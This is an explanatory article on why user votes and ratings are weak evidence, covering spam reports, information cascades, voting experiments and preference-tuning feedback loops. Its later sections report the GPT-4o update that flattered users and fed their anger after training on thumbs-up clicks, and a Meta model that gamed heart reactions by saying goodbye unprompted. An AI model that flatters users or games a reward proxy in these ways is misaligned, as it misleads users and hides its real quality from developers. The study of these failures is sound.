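| One user, 1,000 reports | 1,000 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 accounts, one report each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

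Under the 1/k rule, one user would need 12,367 reports to reach a total of 10. The rule also implicitly assumes a value for ρ that depends on the number of reports. The formula for a single cluster gives the same totals when ρ is 0.27 for ten reports and 0.13 for a thousand. A developer who has estimated ρ from the logs could use that estimate instead.

The 1/k rule also gives the most weight to a user's first report, which could have been a mistake. Dividing the same total weight evenly among the 1,000 reports avoids this by counting each as about 0.0075.

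Neither rule addresses the last row of the table. A per-account limit makes an attack more expensive only if accounts are expensive, and they often aren't. Taylor and colleagues described spammers who created thousands of accounts by outsourcing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out, to people. Bursztein added that per-account limits are themselves a major reason for the busy black market in accounts.

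Limits on senders have the same problem. In a discussion among network operators, one participant suggested that Yahoo could avoid most of its mistakes by waiting for a second complaint about a source before treating that source's mail as spam. Ramasubramanian (2009), in *Yahoo and their mail filters*, replied that "horizontally scaling" spammers would get around this. A spammer who sends from enough machines can keep each one below the threshold.

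### Checking the new filter before release

Bursztein's other recommendations concern the trained filter, so they can work regardless of how many accounts took part. One is to compare the new classifier with the previous one, for example by running both on the same live mail while only the old one decides where messages go. Some differences are normal, since retraining is meant to change the filter. But if the new version lets through a lot of mail that the old one blocked, and most of it comes from forty obscure senders, someone should read that mail before the new version is deployed. An older version should also be kept for comparison, because a patient attacker could spread the change over many versions so that each step looks small.

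The remaining safeguard is what Bursztein called a golden dataset, a curated collection of known attacks and normal messages that every new classifier must label accurately before launch. Votes can't change these labels, so the test will catch an attack that makes the filter worse at recognising familiar spam. It may miss an attack that only helps one new spam campaign get through, because the collection contains no messages like that campaign's.

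### The cost to honest heavy reporters

Some people who send many reports are careless. In 2012 the owner of a mailing list received 23 spam complaints from Yahoo, all from one subscriber and each about a different message. The subscriber didn't remember making any of them and wanted to keep getting the emails. Hildebrandt (2012), in *more questions about Yahoo feedback loop and abuse complaints*, gave the usual explanation that people mistake the spam button for the delete button. With 1/k weights, the 23 complaints would still have counted as 3.7 complaints.

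Other heavy reporters are more accurate than average. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found that over 60% of employees who reported suspicious emails were right at least 80% of the time. Between 13% and 22% were always wrong, depending on whether ordinary spam counted as a correct report, but most of these had reported only one email. The most active tenth, who had reported six or more, were around 5% more accurate than employees as a whole. A strict cap on reports per person would therefore discard reports from slightly better judges while keeping all the reports from people who reported once and were wrong.

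But an advantage of this size doesn't justify a large bonus for active users. If they were right 85% of the time and other users 80%, a Bayesian calculation with independent reports would give each of their reports only about 1.25 times the usual weight.

How much useful evidence a cap discards depends largely on what it applies to. If someone reports 1,000 different spammers, each report is evidence about a different sender, and a cap of 10 reports per user would discard 990 of them. A cap of one report per user per sender would keep them all and still reduce the 23 complaints about one mailing list to one. That works well for sender reputation, which is about whether a particular sender is a spammer.

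Training a shared classifier is different because it depends on what counts as spam in general. All 1,000 reports reflect one person's idea of spam, and some people report every newsletter they have forgotten signing up for. An overall limit therefore makes more sense for training. It also restrains an attacker who uses each account to vote for many different addresses. A service can apply both limits, each to the calculation it suits.

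### What happens to a report now

Large providers increasingly examine the messages that users report and base the label on that examination rather than on the report itself. Years ago, analysts for Microsoft's hosted mail filter read the messages that users had marked "not spam" and found that most of them were spam. Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, announced that language models now grade the phishing emails that customers report to Microsoft, alongside older machine-learning models and human reviewers. The company had previously relied largely on manual review, which often took several hours.

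According to Microsoft's *Submission result definitions in Exchange Online Protection and Defender for Office 365*, the company also checks whether the sender is authentic and examines links and attachments. Even after Microsoft confirms a threat, its filters "might be updated" only after a period of evaluation.

False alarms are one reason for this caution. In most organisations, more than 90% of the emails that users report turn out to be harmless, according to *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a Microsoft post about an AI agent that sorts such reports. That sounds much worse than the accuracy in *Phishing in Organizations*, which was measured per employee. Microsoft was also promoting a product for dealing with false alarms.

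When a grader examines each reported message, the number of reports matters much less as evidence, because a thousand reports of the same email should all produce the same verdict. The grader can still make mistakes, and if one model grades every report, it may misjudge every message of a certain kind. Microsoft's agent also adjusts to written feedback from an organisation's security analysts, so a few people's corrections can greatly affect its verdicts there.

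Google has moved in a similar direction. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, wrote that a new language model was reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. But users' clicks still affect senders directly. In its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google tells bulk senders to keep their daily rate of spam reports below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, because higher rates make their mail less likely to reach the inbox. For a sender with 5,000 delivered messages a day, 0.3% is 15 reports. Because the rate is a share of messages rather than people, one subscriber who reports several emails on the same day can be counted several times.

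False "not spam" votes have much less effect on this rate. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* defines it as the share of messages delivered to engaged recipients' inboxes that those recipients mark as spam. A message that someone moves out of the spam folder counts as delivered to the inbox, so each false vote only adds to the total delivered. A sender with 300 spam reports on 100,000 messages would need 200,000 more messages moved to the inbox this way to lower the rate from 0.3% to 0.1%.

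Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* explains that Gmail's filters learn from signs that users want a sender's mail. Companies openly sell such signs. Warmy's *Email Deliverability* advertises a "warm up" service that builds a history of messages being opened, answered and moved out of the spam folder before a customer's real campaigns begin.

The filter's own decisions also affect the reports it receives. Google warns senders that a high spam rate can suddenly drop to zero because Gmail has started sending their messages to the spam folder, where recipients no longer report them. If a developer retrained the filter on the assumption that no complaints meant no spam, the new version could let the same messages back into the inbox.

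## Experiments with visible ratings: when later verdicts copy earlier ones

People usually report spam in private, but in other settings they often see earlier verdicts before giving their own, for example when a developer's public bug tracker shows how many users have endorsed each complaint. Their verdicts may then be only partly their own. In the early 1990s, economists worked out how strongly earlier verdicts can influence later ones, even when everyone is honest and reasons carefully.

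### How sensible people stop adding information

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) imagine people deciding one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has some private evidence and can see what everyone before them chose, but not why.

The same model applies to corrections. Suppose users vote in turn on whether a chatbot's answer is faulty. Before anyone votes, the answer is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and each user's own judgement is right 70% of the time.

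1. The first user votes according to their own judgement.
2. The second user votes the same way if they agree. If they disagree, the two judgements cancel out, and the model assumes that the user tosses a coin.
3. The third user sees two "faulty" votes but thinks the answer is sound. The first vote multiplies the odds that it is faulty by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The second vote counts for less because it may have been a coin toss. After one "faulty" vote, the second user also votes "faulty" with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 if the answer is faulty, and 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 if it is sound, which multiplies the odds by 1.31. The third user's own judgement divides them by 2.33. That leaves odds of 1.31 to 1, or a 57% chance that the answer is faulty, so the third user votes "faulty" too.

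The fourth user knows that the third would have voted "faulty" regardless of their own judgment, and so learns nothing from that vote. This leaves the fourth user in the same position as the third, and they make the same choice, as does everyone after them. Once two votes agree, the public evidence stays at 2.33 × 1.31, or about 3 to 1, even after a thousand more votes. All 1,002 votes together provide as much evidence as about 1.3 independent ones.

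If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the process starts again with the third user. Cascades still begin quickly. In this example, the chance that none has begun after ten users is 0.04%.

Cascades are also often wrong. If the answer is faulty, the first two votes start a correct cascade with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and a wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, so about 25% of cascades are wrong. That is only slightly better than a single user, who would be wrong 30% of the time. A majority of eleven independent votes would be wrong only 8% of the time. Hiding the order of the votes doesn't help, because a running tally is enough to produce the same cascade.

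In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) independently reached a similar conclusion. In his example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, and restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine people have private evidence for B, but the one whose evidence favours A chooses first. The second person's evidence cancels out the first's, so the second person goes by the 51% and chooses A. Everyone else does the same, although the evidence taken together makes it practically certain that B is better.

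The people in these examples are acting sensibly. The third voter is right 74% of the time by taking the earlier votes into account, compared with 70% by ignoring them. But later people are worse off because they never learn what the third voter thought. Banerjee points out that people might therefore agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices. If the first eleven users in the voting example voted without seeing a tally, later users would start with a majority that is right 92% of the time.

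Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a small amount of new evidence can overturn it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that if private judgements are right 75% of the time, the 1,000th person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. If about ten pieces of independent public evidence also arrive along the way, each no better than one person's judgement, the chance rises to 98%. A developer could supply such evidence by publishing the verdicts of a few raters who judged the answers without seeing the tally.

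### One music chart, run eight times

Real people differ in taste and rarely calculate odds. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how visible choices affect them by running the same music market several times. The 14,341 visitors to the study's website, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers randomly assigned about 20% of the visitors to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

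The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In the first run, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded songs at the top.

Some differences between the worlds would have arisen by chance even if everyone had ignored the counts. To measure these, the researchers split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves, as in an A/A test. In both runs, a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between these halves. Downloads were also more concentrated on the popular songs in every world than in the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second run. The songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

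Visitors to the first run downloaded an average of 1.2 songs if they saw counts and 1.1 if they didn't, so the counts mainly changed which songs people chose. A song's final score therefore depended partly on its quality and partly on who happened to arrive early. More visitors would probably not have removed the effect of the early arrivals. Ordinary sampling error shrinks as a sample grows, but the differences between worlds had become fairly stable by the end, when each world had about 700 people.

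The comparison between the two runs is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each run. A song at the top of a list may attract more listeners even if they ignore its count, so the second run mixed the effect of copying with the effect of greater visibility. Its visitors were also 74% female, compared with 36% in the first run.

A developer normally sees only one world and cannot tell from it whether a consensus is copied or real. The design suggests two remedies. A service can hide the tally from a random fifth of its users and rely on their votes when deciding what to change. It can also divide the other users into several groups with separate tallies. If a complaint is popular in one group and ignored in another of similar size, its total is a poor measure of how many people had the problem.

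### A random first vote

A highly rated comment may attract more up-votes because people copy earlier votes or because the comment is good. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) separated these explanations by assigning the first vote at random. MIT News reported that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on a news site similar to Reddit. Some comments received an artificial up-vote, some received a down-vote, and the rest were controls.

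An artificial up-vote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to up-vote it and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. Comments received the extra vote at random, so differences in their quality cannot explain these effects.

A down-vote had no such lasting effect. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary for general readers, Taylor (2013) explained that some people followed the negative vote while others corrected it with an up-vote, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. The positive effect appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, general news or "fun".

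A visible vote could change people's opinions or prompt people to vote who otherwise wouldn't have. Both kinds of artificial vote increased turnout, but Taylor and his colleagues found little evidence that they attracted a different kind of voter. The same groups of users gave a larger share of up-votes after an artificial up-vote, so changed opinions explain at least part of the effect.

The asymmetry did not hold on Reddit. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cast random votes on 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments there, or left them alone, and recorded the scores four days later. They subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups:

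| | Effect of a random up-vote on the final score | Effect of a random down-vote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | +25% | No lasting effect on average |
| Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit | No clear effect | −37% |

One possible reason is that Reddit ranks posts and comments by score, so a down-vote can move a comment out of sight before anyone can correct the vote. The 37% figure needs some caution. The three groups of Reddit comments should have been nearly equal in size, but they contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments, a much larger difference than chance would produce. If comments dropped out of the groups for different reasons, the groups may not have been comparable. The results for posts, where the groups were almost equal, are more reliable.

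A developer can measure copying without casting false votes by showing the tally to a random half of users, hiding it from the rest, and recording what each person saw. Suppose 25% of the users who see the tally flag an answer, but only 10% of the others do. The 10% is then the better estimate of the share of users who find fault with the answer on their own. Without random assignment, records of what people saw are much less useful, because answers with many visible complaints may really be worse.

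Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which presenting items in random order produced the least biased ratings but risked showing people a lot of uninteresting material. Ranking items by popularity produced inconsistent results, because small early differences affected the final ratings.

Votes can also influence later votes on unrelated items. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) examined 140 million votes in four online news communities and found that people whose comments were rated poorly became more likely to down-vote others. Hiding the tally from other voters would not prevent this, since commenters would still know how their own comments were rated.

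### Crowds that correct themselves

In the theoretical model, a wrong cascade lasts until new evidence arrives. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) argues that real crowds usually recover because people copy less than the theory predicts. An inferior option's lead shrinks unless its share of new choices is at least as large as its share of past ones. If 95% of people have chosen it but only 55% of the next group do, the group after that sees a smaller lead and has less reason to copy.

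In Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another in length after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one other person had given the right answer. At these rates, such errors could not sustain themselves in a sequence of real participants. Van de Rijt also reanalysed the music experiments and found that the differences between popularity and quality were shrinking and seemed to be still shrinking when the trials ended. In his own experiment, which had longer sequences of choices, the better option eventually took the lead in every trial. "Better" here means the option that most people would choose independently, which could still be wrong if they share a bias.

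Recovery can be slow. Van de Rijt gives the example of an inferior option that only 15% of people would choose independently, but that 95% of an early group happens to choose. Suppose each later group is the same size, and the share choosing this option is halfway between 15% and its share of all earlier votes. The next three groups choose it 55%, 45% and 40% of the time. Most new votes go against it from the third group onward, but it keeps its majority in the running total until the seventh. A developer who retrains on the total before then would make the wrong change, but could notice the reversal at the third group by looking at recent votes separately.

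Van de Rijt's argument applies where unpopular options remain as easy to find as popular ones. A ranked feed, or a model that no longer offers an option, can prevent the correction.

A vote from someone who has seen earlier votes can still contain information. Suppose half of the later voters copy the majority and the other half judge for themselves with 70% accuracy. A later voter then joins a "faulty" majority with probability 0.85 if the answer is faulty and 0.65 if it is sound. Each such vote provides about a third as much evidence as an independent one, so ten unanimous votes provide as much as slightly under four independent votes. But a vote against the majority can only come from someone who judged independently, so it provides as much evidence as any independent vote, and discounting all visible votes equally would undercount it.

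Following others can also be the best choice when they know more, such as when an experienced programmer has already tested the code. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of thirty years of research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues conclude that learning from others can combine information efficiently or stop further learning altogether. It is useful for developers to know whether later users checked the answer themselves. Asking "What went wrong?" can help, because someone who reports a new failing example has added evidence even if an earlier complaint prompted them to look.

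### Feedback that passes through a shared model

Users can influence one another's feedback without seeing it if they share a model that learns from them. Suppose half of a chatbot's 1,000 users prefer short answers and half prefer long ones. After a few early complaints about length, the developer makes the answers shorter, and 200 of the users who prefer long answers leave. Now 500 of the remaining 800 users, or 62.5%, prefer short answers. The next batch of feedback therefore seems to confirm that the update was right, even though nobody has copied anyone or changed their mind.

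Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, studied a similar loop involving several models. People choose a model that suits their politics, their feedback moves it further toward their views, and the change affects who chooses it next. The researchers found experimental evidence for the first two steps but only simulated the whole loop.

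The evidence for the first step comes from the same group's earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude, even when the researchers paid participants for accurate answers.

For the second step, the researchers trained pairs of identical open models on artificial feedback, using direct preference optimisation, a form of preference tuning. They took 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed, had each model write eight answers to each question, and created 50 simulated users per question to choose between the answers. Each user preferred the answer most popular with their party in the real survey. In each pair, one copy learned from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from one that was 90% Republican.

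On 160 questions that were not in the training data, the two copies gave different answers 40.9% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12.1% for Mistral-7B and 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over five runs. In every run, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average. The researchers did not train pairs of copies on the same mix of users for comparison, so some of the disagreement may have come from randomness in training. The consistent political direction is stronger evidence that the feedback mattered. The 90/10 split was deliberately extreme, and milder training produced differences of only 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

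Another test, on a smaller Qwen model, bears directly on overcounted evidence. The researchers raised the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 20 and then 50, without changing the questions or the political mix. The difference between the two copies grew from 20.6% to 26.9% and then 32.9%. Simulated users from the same party all had the same preferences, so the extra users mostly repeated what others had already expressed, but training on the repetitions still moved the models further apart. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

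The simulation then lets 5,000 users choose repeatedly among four models. Each user and model has a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and users tend to choose models close to them. After each round, a model at position z moves according to

z(t + 1) = z(t) + η(f̄(t) − z(t)) − λz(t).

Here f̄ is the average feedback from the model's current users, η determines how strongly the model responds to it, and λ pulls the model back towards the centre. The main simulation uses η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01. A model at 0.05 whose users' feedback averages 0.20 moves to 0.05 + 0.0075 − 0.0005 = 0.057. If its audience never changed, it would settle at ηf̄/(η + λ), or about 0.167. But moving right makes the model slightly more attractive to right-wing users and less attractive to others, so f̄ also rises.

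In the simulation, small random differences between the models grew into large ones, and the models mostly kept their original left-to-right order. Under the simulation's assumptions, this happens only when users care enough about political fit and the models respond strongly enough to feedback. The main simulation set users' sensitivity to political fit near the top of the range that the human experiment supports, and other plausible values produced no growth. Nobody has yet shown that real users would switch models because of differences created by feedback.

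To check what drove the growth, Törnberg and colleagues let the simulated users choose as before but randomly shuffled their feedback among the models. The differences largely disappeared, and giving every model the same pooled feedback had a similar effect. In a training experiment with the small Qwen model, replacing separate feedback with feedback from the whole population reduced disagreement between the two copies from 31.9% to 3.8%.

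A company with several models can pool their feedback, but it must then decide how much weight to give each group of users. Pooling between competing companies would be harder. Pooling also does not help a developer with a single model if the people who disliked it have already left. That developer can keep a random group of users on an older version and record which version produced each piece of feedback. In the example of short and long answers, 100 users chosen before the update and kept on the old version would still be split about evenly, which would cast doubt on the 62.5%. That works only if most of them give feedback. If one in ten does, the developer has ten votes, far too few to distinguish 50% from 62.5%.

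## Thumbs-up ratings at OpenAI and Meta: a bias many raters share

In a cascade, people agree because they copy earlier verdicts. They can also agree because they share a taste, such as liking to be told they are right. OpenAI and Meta have both published accounts of training on users' ratings and getting behaviour they didn't want.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

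OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that score well on several reward signals more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also made other changes, including giving the model newer data and changing how it used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the increase in sycophancy.

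A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer loses one point on the primary reward and gains two on the thumbs reward. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.2 points, and training starts to encourage it.

OpenAI blamed the combination of changes, not the votes alone, and described this explanation as an early assessment. To isolate the effect of the votes, it would have had to train the same model again without the new reward.

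Before release, OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users. Its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test could easily have had the same bias as the training, in which case adding more users would have made the result look more certain without correcting the bias.

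By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, take hands-on testing more seriously, and block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers, which could reveal problems sooner, although the volunteers may like flattery as much as other users do.

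### Hearts and goodbyes

A team at Meta had a cleaner comparison. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight they gave to "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can put on an answer. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The researchers trained a second model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested the three versions on real users:

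| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The model with the highest weight learned to say goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

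The experiment also overcounts evidence, which is a simpler problem. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions but calculated significance as if each of the million prompts per version were independent. The 9.7% increase had a p-value of 0.034, and a design effect of 1.18 would make it non-significant. The 28% increase would remain significant with a design effect of almost 9. But correcting the standard errors would not have revealed the problem with the goodbyes, because the hearts really did increase.

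### Thumbs-up predictions in CharacterFlywheel

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a preference model that learned from trained annotators' comparisons of pairs of answers. The researchers also trained models to predict user actions, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

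In a small study, the thumbs-up predictions correlated highly with the preference model's scores and rose over successive versions. Nie and colleagues nevertheless concluded that they were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and waited for the final answer. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over questions, even when a question would have been more useful.
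- Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. This rewarded flattery, and the researchers compared it to the problem in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor could do well by recognising the activity without judging the answer.
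- The predictor relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little on the latest answer.

The first two biases favour particular kinds of answer, so training can exploit them directly. The other two depend mostly on the conversation so far, which is the same for every answer the model might give next. They can make a predictor look accurate even when it is poor at identifying the better answer.

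A measure isn't safe to train on just because it correlates highly with a good one. The correlation describes answers that existing models wrote, but training searches for answers that score even higher and may find ones where the two measures diverge, like the unnecessary goodbyes.

Version 12 showed how this can happen even with the main preference model. That model scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from Meta's internal testers. In a seven-day A/B test, engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, barely changed (+0.05%). Engagement depth, which measures how much active users did, fell by 2.9% (95% interval from −5.6% to −0.2%).

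Nie and colleagues blamed version 12's failure on overfitting to the preference model and decided that later versions should win less than 65% of the comparisons it judged. Their results only weakly support this limit. Versions 11 and 14 won 66.5% and 68.1% on user prompts, yet increased engagement depth by 18.2% and 11.2%. Version 12 stands out more for the 27-point gap between its two win rates, compared with about 3 points for version 11 and 11 points for version 14. One failure is too little evidence for any exact threshold. It also isn't direct evidence against thumbs-up data, though the researchers cited it as a reason to use that data cautiously.

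Meta settled on using the thumbs-up predictions only in rejection sampling. In this method, a model writes several answers to a prompt, reward models score them, and the best answer becomes a training example if its score is high enough. The thumbs-up prediction contributes to the ranking but is never the target of reinforcement learning, so it can only affect which of a few existing answers is selected. It could still favor the most flattering answer each time, and the effect could build up over many versions of the model. Meta's A/B tests might not detect this, since they measure engagement and flattery may keep people chatting.

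### The error that more votes leave behind

Let θ be the value a developer wants to know, and suppose the average of n votes is expected to come out at θ + b. Here b is the shared bias. The error of the average is b plus a random part that is zero on average. When the error is squared and averaged, the cross term disappears, which leaves

expected squared error = b² + σ² × DEFF / n.

DEFF is the design effect. More votes shrink the second term towards zero but do nothing to b².

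For example, suppose a new version of a chatbot gives the better answer in 48% of comparisons, so the old version is slightly better. Users like the new version's agreeable tone and vote for it 52% of the time, which makes b four percentage points. With the design effect of 3.4 from the earlier example of 400 users, the developer would see:

| Votes | 95% interval | Typical error (root mean square) |
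|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46.3% to 57.7% | 4.9 points |
| 10,000 | 50.2% to 53.8% | 4.1 points |
| 100,000 | 51.4% to 52.6% | 4.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 51.8% to 52.2% | 4.0 points |

With 1,000 votes, the interval includes the true value and the developer would see that it is still unclear which version is better, but with 10,000 votes, the worse version wins by a statistically significant margin.

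*Missing data as data* describes how to express this loss as the size of a simple random sample with the same expected squared error. In this example, a million votes are as accurate as 156 independent votes from unbiased people. The design effect alone would give about 294,000. The 1/ρ ceiling is close to 156 if b is treated as a random error of about four points that all voters share. Two votes would then have a correlation of b²/(b² + σ²), or 0.0064, and 1/ρ would be 157.

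Real surveys have made errors of this kind. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of how many Indian adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine in mid-2021. The larger one typically had 25,000 responses and was off by 37% on average. The smaller one had about 2,700 responses but was more carefully designed, and was off by 14%.

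Cluster corrections cannot fix this because they change only the design effect (DEFF). If the developer with 10,000 votes used a design effect of 34, the interval would widen to 46.3%–57.7%. It would include 48% again but still be centred on 52%. With a million votes, the design effect would have to be 3,400 to give the same interval. The developer can't work out from the log how much to widen the interval, because an unbiased group that preferred the new version 52% of the time would leave the same votes.

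A bias cancels out of an A/B test only if it affects both versions equally, as the effect of popular ads did at Facebook. Raters' preference for agreement favours whichever version agrees with them more, so it remains in the measured difference between the versions.

Whether a preference counts as a bias also depends on what the developer wants to measure. If the developer wants to know which answer people enjoy more at the time, 52% is correct and b is zero. The preference becomes a source of error when the developer treats enjoyment as a measure of accuracy or usefulness.

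### When only some ratings shift

A bias may affect only some ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that paid annotators under strain, for example after hours of reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

If a fraction f of ratings come from people in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall average becomes

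(1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ,

where p₀ is the usual probability. The correlation between raters doesn't appear in this formula. If a fifth of the ratings shift by 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points whether the raters are independent or not.

Correlation between raters instead makes a shift in the ratings harder to detect. With 1,000 independent raters, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 1.6 points. If the raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation ρ within each group is 0.1, the design effect is 20.9 and the effective sample size is 48. The standard error is then about 7 points, and a 3-point shift would be very hard to detect even in comparison with an unaffected group.

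Training can amplify a small shift in ratings. If raters would usually split 50–50 between two answers and the shift makes it 53–47, a reward model that fits the votes exactly gives the favoured answer an advantage of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the original model. At the theoretical optimum, the odds of the favoured answer over the other rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ). With λ = 0.1, the factor is 3.3, so a model that was equally likely to give either answer would choose the favoured one 77% of the time.

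All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and nobody has measured f, δ or ρ for this kind of strain in preference ratings. Most of the evidence that annotators work under severe strain comes from content moderation. A company with records of each rater's sessions could check whether the same person's preferences drift during a shift.

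Keeping only the ratings on which several people agree does not remove a bias they share. In one of Meta's experiments, three annotators compared each pair of answers. Training barely changed a preference model's accuracy on labels from one randomly chosen annotator, but raised it from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three agreed. Agreement thus helped to remove random noise, but three annotators with the same bias would also have agreed.

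### Who chooses to rate

People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't, or rate only certain answers. This can produce a large bias even if every rating is honest and correct. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and the developer sees 400 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down. At least three situations fit these numbers equally well:

| Good answers | Share of good answers that get a rating | Share of bad answers that get a rating |
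|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 8% | 8% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 5% |

The developer has only two counts from which to estimate three unknowns: the quality of the answers and the two rating rates. The developer therefore could not tell which row is right by collecting more ratings of the same kind.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) proposes a correction based on a hierarchical Bayesian model. A program first groups conversations by topic. For each topic, the model estimates the quality of the answers and the two rating rates, drawing on data from other topics when the topic has little of its own. It then averages the estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all traffic rather than its share of the feedback.

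The model needs prior assumptions about the rating rates to distinguish between the possible explanations. Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that people rate about 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones, with considerable uncertainty about both figures.

They tested the method on about 10,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public data set, using GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating which answers received feedback. GPT-4's scores put the share of good answers at 62.5%. The simple average of the ratings was 26.2%, while the corrected estimate was 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. The corrected interval contained the true value in all 50 simulations. A simpler model, which reweighted topics but treated good and bad answers as equally likely to receive a rating, gave much narrower intervals that never contained the true value.

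The correction can also increase the error. When the researchers made people equally likely to rate good and bad answers, the simple average was off by 2.5 points and the corrected estimate by 12.5.

The simulation also favoured the method, because it drew the rating rates for good answers from a range centred on 7%, the same centre the model assumed. For real services, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the assumptions from the observed numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, provisionally guessing that half of all answers are good. Putting those settings back into the equations gives a quality of 50% whatever the observed numbers are. The assumptions are loose enough to allow other values, but a developer whose chatbot gives good answers 80% of the time would still start from an estimate of 50%.

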